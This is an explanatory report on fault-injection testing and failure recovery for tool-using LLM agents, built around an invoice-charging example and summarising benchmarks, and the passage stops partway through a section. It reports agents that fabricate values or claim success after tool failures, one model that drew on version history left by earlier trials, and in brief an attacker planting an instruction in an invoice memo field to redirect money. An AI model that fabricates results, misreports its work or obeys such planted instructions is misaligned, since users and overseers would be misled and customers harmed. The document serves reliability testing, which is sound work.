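# Adversarial testing and failure recovery for LLM agent systems

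## What an agent system is and how it fails

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. An LLM agent system connects one to software that turns some of its text into actions, such as a payment, a database query or an email. The services behind those actions sometimes break. Adversarial testing of an agent system means deliberately breaking these services, or interrupting a task halfway, to see whether the system still finishes the job, stops and reports that it could not, or does damage. Failure recovery is what the system does after a failure to get back to a correct result.

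### The parts and one normal run

Without tools, a model can only list steps for a person to carry out (Granados, 2026). An agent system adds a second program, the harness, which sends the model its prompts, carries out the actions the model requests and stores what has happened so far. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes the resulting loop. At each step, the model names the tools to call and their inputs, the tools run, and their outputs go back to the model as new text. The loop ends when the model requests no more tools.

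Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. With its July 2026 release, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, the application that coordinates the model, and servers, each of which offers a service's tools. The host runs a separate client for each server and keeps the whole conversation. A server receives only what it needs for its own calls and cannot see into other servers.

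Take an agent that must charge a customer $120 for an invoice, open a ticket that records the payment, and email the finance team. When everything works, the run goes like this:

1. The harness asks the payment, ticket and mail servers for their tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The harness gives these to the model along with the task.
2. The model writes a request to call the payment tool, with the customer, the invoice and the amount. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises that a person should always be able to refuse a call at this point.
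3. The payment service takes the $120 and replies with a charge number, which the harness adds to the conversation.
4. The model requests a ticket that cites the charge number, and the ticket service replies with a ticket number.
5. The model requests an email to finance that cites both numbers, and the mail service accepts it.
6. The model writes its final report: the customer has paid, the ticket is open, finance knows.

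The charge number gets from step 3 to step 5 only because the model copies it. MCP has no session that ties one call to the next, so the protocol won't catch a miscopied digit.

MCP reports errors in two ways. A tool execution error, such as a date out of range or a service that is down, comes back as an ordinary reply with an error flag, so that the model can read it and try something else. A protocol error, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, comes back outside the normal reply. The specification allows the harness to show protocol errors to the model, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the official development kit's documentation, states that the model never sees them. The same model may therefore receive different information about the same failure in two harnesses, which is one reason why a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together.

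### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

The charge, the ticket and the email are side effects, which are changes the agent makes outside itself. Looking up the invoice is also a tool call, but it has no side effects.

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the reader can ignore it or ask again. If an agent makes a wrong charge, it stays on the customer's card after the conversation ends, and asking again may charge the customer another $120. (Payment services can prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize a repeated request.) Some side effects are also easier to reverse than others. A refund offsets a charge and a clerk can close a ticket, but nobody can unsend an email that finance has already read and acted on.

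Actions can also stop halfway, and this can be harder to notice than a half-finished essay. If the run fails after step 3, the customer sees a finished payment, but there is no sign of it for the finance team.

An agent's account of what it did can also differ from what happened. A run is one attempt at a task, and a trace is the stored record of its steps. Anthropic calls these a "trial" and a "transcript" in its engineering guidance on evaluating agents. A trace that ends with "the customer has paid" proves only that the model wrote those words, so confirming the payment requires checking the payment service's ledger.

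### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, which studies how far people can justifiably rely on a computer system, gives distinct meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for these terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

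Suppose the agent looks up the invoice before charging, and the billing database returns $210 instead of $120. The corrupted reply is the fault. The error is the figure 210, which stays in the conversation and goes to the model again at every later step. The failure occurs when the payment service takes $210 from the customer. Before then, the harness could catch the error by comparing the amount with the original order, or a person could notice it at the confirmation prompt. Many errors never cause a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues point out. Much of what people call recovery consists of stopping errors before they cause one.

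Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Returning $210 was a failure of the billing database, perhaps caused by a bug in an import script, but for the agent system it is an external fault. If finance then books $210, the agent's failure becomes a fault in the accounts. In the taxonomy, an external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the external one in. Here the vulnerability is the missing comparison. It stays dormant as long as the database returns correct figures, so a system can run for months with no visible sign of it.

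It also matters whether anyone learns of the failure. An agent that cannot reach the payment service and reports that it made no charge has failed visibly, and finance loses some time. An agent that wrongly charges $210 and reports the invoice as paid has failed silently. In writing on agents, "silent failure" usually means a wrong result that looks like success, but Avižienis and colleagues call that an "unsignaled" failure and reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.

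### Accident, tester and attacker

The $210 figure could have come from a bug, a tester or a thief, and the agent would receive the same characters each time. The three differ in how they determine the timing and content of what the agent receives.

This kind of testing is adversarial because the tester imitates accidents but picks the worst moment for them. In the invoice task, that moment comes after the payment service has taken the $120 but before its reply reaches the harness. A random network outage will rarely fall in so short a window, but a tester can cause one there on every run.

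An attacker also chooses the content and adapts it after each attempt. The attacker might forge a reply, or write an instruction in the invoice's memo field to send money elsewhere. Prompt-injection benchmarks such as AgentDojo measure resistance to such attacks by planting hostile instructions in the data that tools return. In 2025, Iannillo criticized robustness research for concentrating on attacks through the prompt and overlooking crashes and timeouts.

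Agents that resist attacks can still handle accidental faults badly. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test workbench that alters tool replies, tried twelve kinds of fault on five agent configurations and scored the results out of ten. Average scores ranged from 7.8 to 10 on the four security faults and from 4.2 to 5.2 on the four data-quality faults. The two sets may not be equally hard, but an agent that resists a planted command can evidently still accept a bad number. From here on, this report deals mainly with simulated accidents.

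### Where the method comes from

Engineers deliberately caused faults in computers long before LLM agents existed. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) explains that a crash tends to destroy the evidence of its own cause and is very hard to recreate in a large system. Causing a fault deliberately and observing the result is easier. Some laboratories forced extra current into the pins of a chip. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation. The other served as a reference, so any difference between the two revealed a flipped bit. Software methods, which overwrite memory or registers while a program runs, later made expensive hardware unnecessary for many purposes.

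Hsueh and colleagues also state a limit that still holds. Fault injection shows how a system responds to the faults the tester imitates, but it cannot measure the mean time between failures, because the tester decides how often those faults occur.

The streaming company Netflix applied the idea to a live service. Its program Chaos Monkey shut down working servers at random during business hours, with engineers standing by, so that the same loss at 3 am on a Sunday would go unnoticed (Netflix, 2011). The company compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every week to practise changing it. A companion program, Latency Monkey, delayed the replies that services sent each other. A long enough delay could imitate a failed service without switching anything off, so Latency Monkey is probably the closest precursor of today's tests on agents' tools.

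Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned the practice into an experimental method. The experimenter picks a measure of normal behaviour, which at Netflix was the number of videos viewers start each second, and predicts that a given fault will leave it unchanged. The experimenter then applies the fault to a small group of users and compares them with a control group. In the paper's example, the fault is disabling the service that records where a viewer stopped watching, and the prediction is that people will start just as many videos without it. Basiri and colleagues recommend basing each experiment on such a prediction, drawing the faults from real events, automating the experiments and running them in production. Control groups are easy to use when testing agents, but running the tests in production is harder, because an agent under test on live payments would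 take real customers' money.

The first proposals to apply this to LLM agents date from 2025. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) set out a doctoral research plan for systems in which several agents work together, but had no experiments on agents yet. Iannillo ran experiments the same year with ChaosLLM, which wrapped each tool in a thin layer that could make the tool unreachable, slow or permanently unresponsive, or make its output garbled or slightly wrong. Three OpenAI models attempted five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, for a total of 225 runs. Slow tools did no harm in any of 45 runs. Slightly wrong values led to a confident wrong answer in 24 of 45 runs according to the results table, though the text gives 26.

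Those models are old now, and the tasks had no side effects. The second limitation matters because in every run that succeeded despite a hung tool, the model had never called that tool and had worked out the answer itself. That can work for calculating a restaurant bill, but not for an action such as charging a card.

More tools followed quickly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic application of chaos engineering to agent evaluation, though that claim depends heavily on what counts as "systematic". By October 2026, researchers could inject faults at several points in the system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) disturbs the messages that agents send each other, and cites a tool called AgentChaos that alters the model's replies. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content, delays and malformed data between the harness and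 its MCP tools.

### What an ordinary benchmark score leaves out

In software development, the "happy path" is the course a program takes when nothing goes wrong. Basiri and colleagues warn that engineers are strongly tempted to test little else, and cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to the mishandling of non-fatal errors. Agent benchmarks also mostly test the happy path. *ReliabilityBench* compares itself with six others, including ToolBench, SWE-bench and τ-bench. Five of them inject no faults, and the sixth injects them only in part.

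An ordinary benchmark measures only *a*, the agent's success rate when every tool works. The agent's overall success rate also depends on *b*, its success rate when some tool fails, and *q*, the share of runs in which some tool fails. The overall rate is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

Waiting for natural faults is not a good way to measure *b* either. Suppose that each of the three calls in the invoice task fails independently 1% of the time, so that *q* is about 3%, and that *a* is 95%. An agent that succeeds as often with faults as without them succeeds in 95% of all runs. An agent that never recovers from a fault succeeds in about 92%. A small trial could easily miss that difference. Yet over 10,000 invoices, about 300 runs meet a fault, and in those runs a customer may pay twice.

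Injecting faults at a high rate makes *b* visible. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Lewandowska (2026) injected faults into 30% of tool calls. The success rate of GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84.5% to 68.9%, and that of Gorilla-7B, a small open model, fell from 71.2% to 45.3%. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is still instructive because the faults widened the gap between them from 13 points to almost 24.

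### Five pressures on the invoice task

Upstream errors occur earliest in the run. A service may refuse a call, return a wrong figure, or take the $120 without its reply reaching the agent. An interruption occurs when, for example, the harness crashes between the charge and the ticket, and whatever resumes the task has to know which steps already happened. Termination leaves no later step to fix things, so if an operator stops the run for good after the charge, someone has to decide whether to refund the customer or finish the paperwork by hand.

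The operator may also hand the work to a cheaper model, which might do as well when the tools work but worse when one fails. Finally, an auditor may ask months later for an account of every action. The payment service can show a charge and the ticket service can show a ticket, but only the host had the conversation that connects them, and it may not have saved it.

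## How a failure test is built and checked

A failure test compares fault-free runs of a task with runs that have one known fault. Before the first run, the tester decides what the fault is, which call it affects, how long it lasts, what the correct result is and how to grade the agent.

### One test for the invoice task

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the agent catches a false confirmation. The ticket service answers the agent's request with a success message and a ticket number but stores nothing. A real service can do this if it confirms a change before saving it and the save then fails.

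Next, the tester picks which call the fault will hit. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which covers nine kinds of fault in 30 tasks, defines each fault's target by a tool's name and, optionally, some text that the call's inputs must contain. The fault hits the first matching call. In this example, the target is a call to the ticket tool whose inputs include the invoice number. Targeting the second call of the run would be less reliable, because if the agent looked up the customer first, the fault would hit a different tool.

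Persistence is how long the fault lasts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a timeout clears on a retry with probability one half, while a permission refusal never clears. For the ticket fault, what counts as a good run depends on persistence. If the service fails once, a careful agent can look for the ticket, find none and open one. If it fails every time, no agent can produce a ticket, and the best possible result is an honest failure, in which the agent reports that it did not finish the task.

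The control is the same task without the fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) pairs each run that contains an injected error with a clean run, so that an agent's ordinary mistakes do not count as effects of the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects a fault only where the agent has already solved the clean task. This removes a good deal of noise, but different agents then face different tests. For one kind of fault, the agents qualified for 18 to 22 of the 30 cases.

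The ground truth describes the services after a correct run. The payment ledger holds exactly one charge of $120 to this customer, the ticket database holds one open ticket with the charge number, and finance has one email with both numbers. The check must require exactly one charge, because a check for any charge would also pass a run that charged the customer twice. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, grade 507 business tasks this way. Their checks reject wrong, missing and extra changes, and a run must pass all of them.

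Someone should also solve the task with the fault in place, to prove that a correct result is possible. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task and warns that a task no agent passes is usually broken. Faulty answer keys are common even in well-known benchmarks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, because earlier auditors had found errors in the other 24.

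The tester should write the grading rule last, but before seeing any results. For the one-time fault, a run passes if the services match the ground truth and the agent's final report is true. For the permanent fault, a run must get credit if the agent makes one charge and reports the missing ticket.

The tester resets every service before each run. Otherwise, a ticket left over from an earlier run could be mistaken for the missing one. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by earlier trials.

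### Replaying a run with one reply changed

Many testers inject faults at random and use a seed, a starting number that makes a random sequence repeatable. The injector in *ReliabilityBench*, for example, draws a random number before each tool call to decide whether the call fails. Reusing a seed repeats the draws, but the test can still change, because if the agent makes one extra tool call, every later draw applies to a different call.

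A fixed seed does not guarantee that a model will repeat its output, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out. Testers often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, but a hosted model's output still varies. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that the server's calculations change with the number of requests it processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did repeat its output exactly.

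*AgentCheck* leaves the model live and holds the tools' replies fixed instead:

1. In the clean run, the agent works with its real tools. The workbench records every reply, together with the tool's name, the inputs and the position of the call.
2. In the faulted run, the agent starts again. A call that matches the record gets the recorded reply, except for one chosen call, whose reply the workbench alters. If the agent departs from the recorded path, its new calls go to the real tools.
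3. In the mitigated run, the developer adds a fix and the agent meets the identical fault at the same call. The workbench confirms the fix only if every check that failed in the second run now passes.

In one case, the weakest of the five agents, built on Llama 3.3 70B, had to validate a job schedule. The validation tool timed out, and the agent reported success without receiving a verdict. The developers then made the harness retry failed calls. When the same timeout occurred again, the retry returned the real verdict and the agent passed.

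The clean run makes real tool calls, and so does any later run that leaves the recorded path. The workbench's live comparisons are therefore meant for read-only or sandboxed services.

A fix can also pass the test without working in real use. Retrying raised the Llama agent's score on permission refusals from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but asking again rarely turns a real refusal into a permission. The retry presumably worked because the injected refusal affected only one call, so the higher score reflects the test's persistence rule more than the quality of the fix. Retrying did not help with outdated data, where the score went from 4 to 3.

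Small differences between scores also need caution. The developers reran 36 scenarios and got identical verdicts, but the Llama agent without any fix passed 77 of 120 scenarios in the comparison of agents and 72 of 120 in the experiment on fixes. A fix that appears to gain five scenarios may therefore have had no effect.

When the fix is in a tool's own code, replaying the whole recorded run can't check it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an incident in which a tool took the refund amount from the order number. A test that replays the tool's recorded reply returns the wrong refund even after the code is repaired. The paper's method instead replays the model's recorded request and runs the new tool code live. In all six such incidents, this method distinguished broken code from repaired code, while full replay failed both versions.

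Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. Their tests detected 51 of them, and full replay detected none. Most of the rest were undetectable from a single recorded input, which is a good reason to record more than one. The incidents were short and used simulated models. The software also cannot yet reproduce an exception recorded at a replayed call, which seriously limits its use for testing timeouts.

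Replaying the start of a run is safe only under certain conditions. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reuses a recorded reply only when the new call matches the old one in position and content, and requires the tester to restore any outside state that matters. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how often replay reproduces the original results by re-executing the recorded code from 71 failed runs, without calling a model. The runs came from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared seed and time limit, 42 runs reproduced their printed outputs, database changes and test verdict. Resetting the seed before every step raised that number to 68.

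Most of the difference was harmless, such as a changed expiry time in a printed login token. In four runs, however, the outputs and the verdict matched but the database contents did not, so comparing only outputs and verdicts would have made these replays look perfect.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of its reliability. Two measures summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result.

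If its runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost exactly 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight patches and keep the one that works, but not the invoice task, where each attempt may charge the customer's card.

To estimate these measures, the tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass^k for one task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all of them:

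pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The tester then averages over tasks. Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^8 estimate of 9/45, or 20%, and ten give 100%. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, these estimates average to the correct 43%, but the estimate from a single task is very rough.

Raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power *k* gives the wrong pass^k when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 score of 50%. An agent that solves every task half the time has the same 50% average, but its pass^8 score is 0.4%.

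Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times and found something close to the first pattern. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%, far above the 0.03% expected from raising 66.5% to the twentieth power. Agents with similar single-run success rates can also differ widely in pass^20. Kimi-K3 was about nine points behind Claude Opus 5 on single runs, at 57.4%, but about 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 11% of them every time.

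The 43% figure also assumes that the runs fail independently. If eight runs share a server that is short of memory, they may all fail together, and the result would reflect the memory shortage rather than the agent's behavior.

### ReliabilityBench's surface

*ReliabilityBench* combines repetition with two kinds of stress. Its central measure is R(*k*, ε, λ), the average pass^k over all tasks when the tester rewords the instructions with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, the tester swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At ε = 0.2, the tester also adds irrelevant details and corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls suffer a fault, such as a timeout, a rate limit (a refusal because of too many requests), a truncated reply or old data. A plot of R against the three settings is a surface that slopes down as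 conditions get worse.

The experiment had 1,280 runs, which the benchmark calls episodes. In 960 of them, two models attempted 20 tasks in two agent designs, at three levels of rewording and two of fault intensity, with each combination run twice. The other 320 runs tested kinds of fault separately. The ReAct design alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures and revises its approach.

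Rewording alone lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. With faults present, ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 errors it encountered (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The paper concludes that simpler designs hold up better under stress. That may be true, but chance alone would produce a recovery gap this large about one time in eight, if each error is treated as an independent trial.

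The evidence for the ranking of faults is even weaker. *ReliabilityBench* ranks rate limits as the most damaging kind because agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 96.25% of runs with a mixture of faults. Each group had 80 runs, so the difference is only two successes (75 against 77).

The models were GPT-4o, from May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose price the paper quotes as of December 2024. Both are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment also tested no *k* above 2. The surface is useful for planning a test, but so far the data cover only a small part of it.

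### Whether the fault reached the agent

A scheduled fault does not always reach the agent. *ReliabilityBench*'s design implies 120 ReAct runs for each model at λ = 0.2, but ReAct encountered 47 errors, so most of those runs probably had no explicit error.

Runs that no fault reaches pull the score towards the agent's ordinary success rate and make the agent look sturdier than it is.

The harness can also clear a fault before it reaches the model. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from spring 2026, with a fault probability of 0.2. They divided each agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, and most models scored close to the maximum of 1. This is the best evidence that recent agents can handle plain technical errors. However, the harness retries temporary service failures up to three times, and the model never has to handle a failure that a retry clears.

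The remedy is to log when the altered reply enters the conversation. He et al. did this and showed that 1,189 of their 1,191 faults took effect. A tester should report success separately for the runs in which the agent encountered the fault. The other runs are still worth checking, because an agent that never calls the ticket tool avoids the ticket fault but fails the task anyway.

Even a successfully injected fault may be irrelevant, because the model can sometimes do the task without the tool. In Iannillo's restaurant-bill experiment, a hung calculator didn't affect the agents because they never called it. In a test from *AgentCheck*, agents had to give India's current population, and the altered tool reply contained the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented that figure as current. The other two gave roughly 1.43 billion, which counts as a pass, but their result is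 harder to interpret because they may have noticed the old date or known the newer figure from training.

A second control that removes the tool would help to separate these explanations. If the agent still answers correctly, the task cannot test whether it relies on that tool. The invoice task largely avoids this problem because a new charge number is not in any model's training data.

### Whether the agent could have known

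Suppose the fault occurs and the agent tells finance about a ticket that does not exist. The agent may have ignored evidence that the ticket didn't exist, or it may never have had that evidence. SSCBench (He et al.) is built around this distinction.

One of their faults works like the false ticket confirmation. A customer asks to change a flight, and the airline's tool returns "success" but doesn't change the reservation. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and then reads the unchanged reservation. In another run, it reads the unchanged reservation first but still makes the same false statement. A test that records only the fault and the false statement would not distinguish these runs.

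He and colleagues therefore define what counts as evidence against a false reply. The evidence must come from a source with at least as much authority as the reply, concern the same record and request, and rest on information that the tester has not altered. Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it must also contradict the reply. In the invoice task, a search of the ticket database that finds nothing would qualify, but a missing notification email would count only if the agent had reason to expect one. The researchers add a case to the benchmark only after showing that an agent could obtain such evidence in time with its ordinary tools.

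They then checked whether the evidence in each run entered the conversation before or after the agent first used the disputed fact. Agents relied on the false flight confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. Evidence against it arrived before first use in 17 of those runs, after first use in 27, and never in the other 57. Only the 17 runs support a claim that agents disregarded evidence they already had.

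Models with the same failure rate can behave differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false confirmation in every run that the researchers could judge, but the DeepSeek agent never reread the reservation, while the Terra agent usually did so, but too late. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the fact in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the false confirmation in only one.

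An agent that doesn't check its results is still unsafe to handle invoices unsupervised. But the distinction affects the repair, because if the agent never checks, the harness can read each ticket back automatically. In a paired experiment, He and colleagues removed a cue that had led agents to reread the reservation, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

Reading back does not solve every problem. Another fault moved a return flight to an earlier date. This date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply, so agents had the evidence from the start, but they used the wrong date in all 149 runs.

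Recovery also has stages that a single score doesn't distinguish. Of the 17 runs with timely evidence about the flight change, 14 still ended with the agent endorsing the false claim. Of the 27 with late evidence, 26 ended with the agent no longer endorsing it. He et al. call dropping the false claim "revision" and distinguish it from preventing the error or repairing its effects. Even if the invoice agent admits at the end that there is no ticket, finance may still have an email that cites one.

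### When a language model is the judge

Testers often use another language model to judge whether an agent relied on a false fact, because the judgment often requires interpreting what the agent wrote. Researchers commonly measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *AgentCheck*, two people judged whether an agent had detected a failure, and their kappa was 0.75. The model judge's kappa was 0.78 with one of them and 0.72 with the other, so it agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

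On another question, the same kind of judge gave results that conflicted with the workbench's fixed rules. The agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the rules in 105 of 120 scenarios, but according to the judge, it treated faulty data as correct in 55% of its runs. The developers regard the judge's figure as an upper bound and base the verdict on the rules.

SSCBench suggests why such judges accuse too many agents. In its test, a model judge received the full trace and a description of the fault. The judge flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had met the fault but not relied on it, and 5 of 32 clean runs. It seems to have detected the presence of a fault rather than a mistake by the agent. Three human reviewers with written definitions agreed with one another almost perfectly on the same question, with a kappa of 0.97 (by a related measure for three raters).

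A tester who validates a judge only on clean runs and obvious failures will miss this bias, so the sample also needs runs in which something broke and the agent handled it well.

### Three ways to grade the same run

A tester can grade the agent's final answer, the state of the services afterwards, or the steps the agent took. In the invoice test, suppose that the first method looks for a report of a payment, a ticket and an email. The second compares the services with the ground truth. The third expects exactly three calls, in the order charge, ticket, email. The methods disagree as follows:

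| What happens after the false ticket confirmation | Final answer | State of services | Exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails finance and reports success | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The agent finds no ticket, opens it again, emails finance and reports success | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The ticket service never saves anything; the agent tells finance so and reports the missing ticket | Fail | Fail | Fail |

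The first run fails silently, and the failure is visible only in the state of the services. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs also consist of valid actions and end cleanly. In the second run, the agent is careful, but it is marked down on the step check for making extra calls. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed order of calls because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee.

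Checking the result can also be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the benchmark marked it as a failure. On another benchmark, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers corrected the grading and the tasks and loosened the harness. The original grader had, for example, rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991.

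The final state of the services can also hide what happened during the run. If the agent charges the customer twice and refunds one payment, the final balance is correct. Only the individual ledger entries or the trace show that the customer was temporarily overcharged $240. A state check also covers only what its designer thought to include, as Liu and Lu's four mismatched databases illustrate.

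All three methods mark the third run as a failure, although no agent could have done better. A workable rule for failure tests is therefore to compare the agent's final report with the state of the services. If the services are in the correct state and the report is true, the run passes. If the work is incomplete and the agent says so, the run is an honest failure. If the agent reports a ticket that is not in the database, the run is a silent failure. Testers can then use the trace to explain the result and to catch harm that the agent has since undone.

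## Errors and wrong data from tools

Whether an agent fails honestly or silently depends a great deal on what the failing tool returns. A visible fault gives the agent a sign of trouble, such as a timeout, a refusal or an outage message. An invisible fault gives it a well-formed reply that is incomplete, out of date or false. For example, the invoice agent gets an error message if the billing database is down, but it gets no warning that the $210 figure is false.

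### How much an error message matters

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected visible and invisible faults into 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. The visible faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. For the invisible fault, the tool worked but its reply contained a changed number, a shortened list or a wrong field. A language-model judge, which did not know which runs had faults, decided whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. Across six models, agents did so in 91.3% of runs with a visible fault and 58.8% of runs with an invisible one. The 58.8% overstates how well they detected invisible faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without a fault.

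Agents detected the three visible faults at rates within one percentage point of each other, even though a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. They seem to react to the error message itself, regardless of which fault caused it.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper divide. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up values, such as a bank balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool's reply had an error status, the model reported the failure honestly every time under their main prompt. When the status was "ok", the model answered dishonestly in 45.3% of cases if the value was blacked out, 18.6% if it was out of date, and 3.5% if the reply was cut off before the value. Some of the answers counted as dishonest would probably not deceive a reader, because they repeated a garbled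 value as if it were the balance. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

### The proper response to each fault

An agent can respond to a fault by retrying the call, switching to another tool, replanning (finding a different sequence of steps to the same result), or reporting that it cannot do the task. The right choice depends on the fault:

| What the agent receives | Example in the invoice task | Proper response |
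|---|---|---|
| A temporary error | The ticket service is overloaded | Retry once or twice, then switch tools or report |
| A correctable error | The ticket request lacks a required field | Correct the request and call again |
| A refusal | The agent may not read the billing database | Do not retry; use another permitted source or report |
| A missing record | No invoice has that number | Search for the right number; do not guess the contents |
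| Incomplete or garbled data | Only half of the invoice's lines arrive | Read once more, then use another source or report |
| False data that looks normal | The amount is $210 instead of $120 | Compare it with an independent record before charging |

The first five rows combine the recovery guide in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* with the error categories in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026). The last row applies He and colleagues' rule that evidence against a false reply must come from data the fault has not affected. Retrying a lookup is safe, but retrying a payment request that timed out could charge the customer twice.

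### What agents did in 2,100 faulted runs

The most detailed evidence on how agents actually respond comes from RetryRealistic, the testbed behind *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Its eight tools read and write real files, query small databases, run shell commands and call a local web server. Some of its errors are therefore genuine. To produce a permission refusal, for example, the testers lock a file and let the operating system refuse access. Four models attempted the 30 tasks with every kind of fault that suited each task, three times over. A separate judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one:

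| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Fabrication means the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Honest failure includes runs that gave no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, and a success rate alone would not show this difference.

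The percentages are not adjusted for tasks that a model would have failed anyway, so Llama-3.1-8B's 18.9% may partly reflect general weakness rather than poor recovery. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, and the two Llama models date from 2024.

Partial data led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of runs, followed by malformed output at 16.4%. The true figure for partial data is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool's reply contained nothing that the injector could shorten or distort. Permission refusals mostly led to honest failure (78.1%). Among the runs that did not recover, agents fabricated about 63% of the time after partial data and 16% after a permission refusal.

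The kind of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication, 1.6 times as much as the model, which explains about 4%. This supports the paper's conclusion that the kind of fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation has other sources, presumably including the tasks themselves.

### A total computed from half the rows

In one run, an agent had to add up revenue, and the correct total was $48,750. The injector let the agent's read succeed but returned only half of the rows, which added up to $32,000. The agent then reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

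The agent used real rows and added them correctly. Its mistake was to say "across all rows" without checking how many rows there were. A reader would have no reason to doubt the answer.

An independent count of the rows would have shown that some were missing. Rereading the rows would not have helped, because this fault persists. In tasks that use a database, the agent could also have computed the sum with a query, which would have returned a single row that this injector cannot shorten.

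The same thing could happen to the invoice agent. Suppose the invoice has four lines that total $120, but the tool returns only the first two, which total $70. An agent that adds up the lines will charge $70 and report the invoice as paid, unless it compares its sum with the total printed on the invoice. Many services return long lists one page at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page can make this mistake even when the tool is working correctly.

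### Silent ingestion

When a fault never cleared, agents fabricated less often after many failed retries, even though they had fewer steps left. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of 1,322 runs. Those that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of 129 runs and failed honestly in 82.2%.

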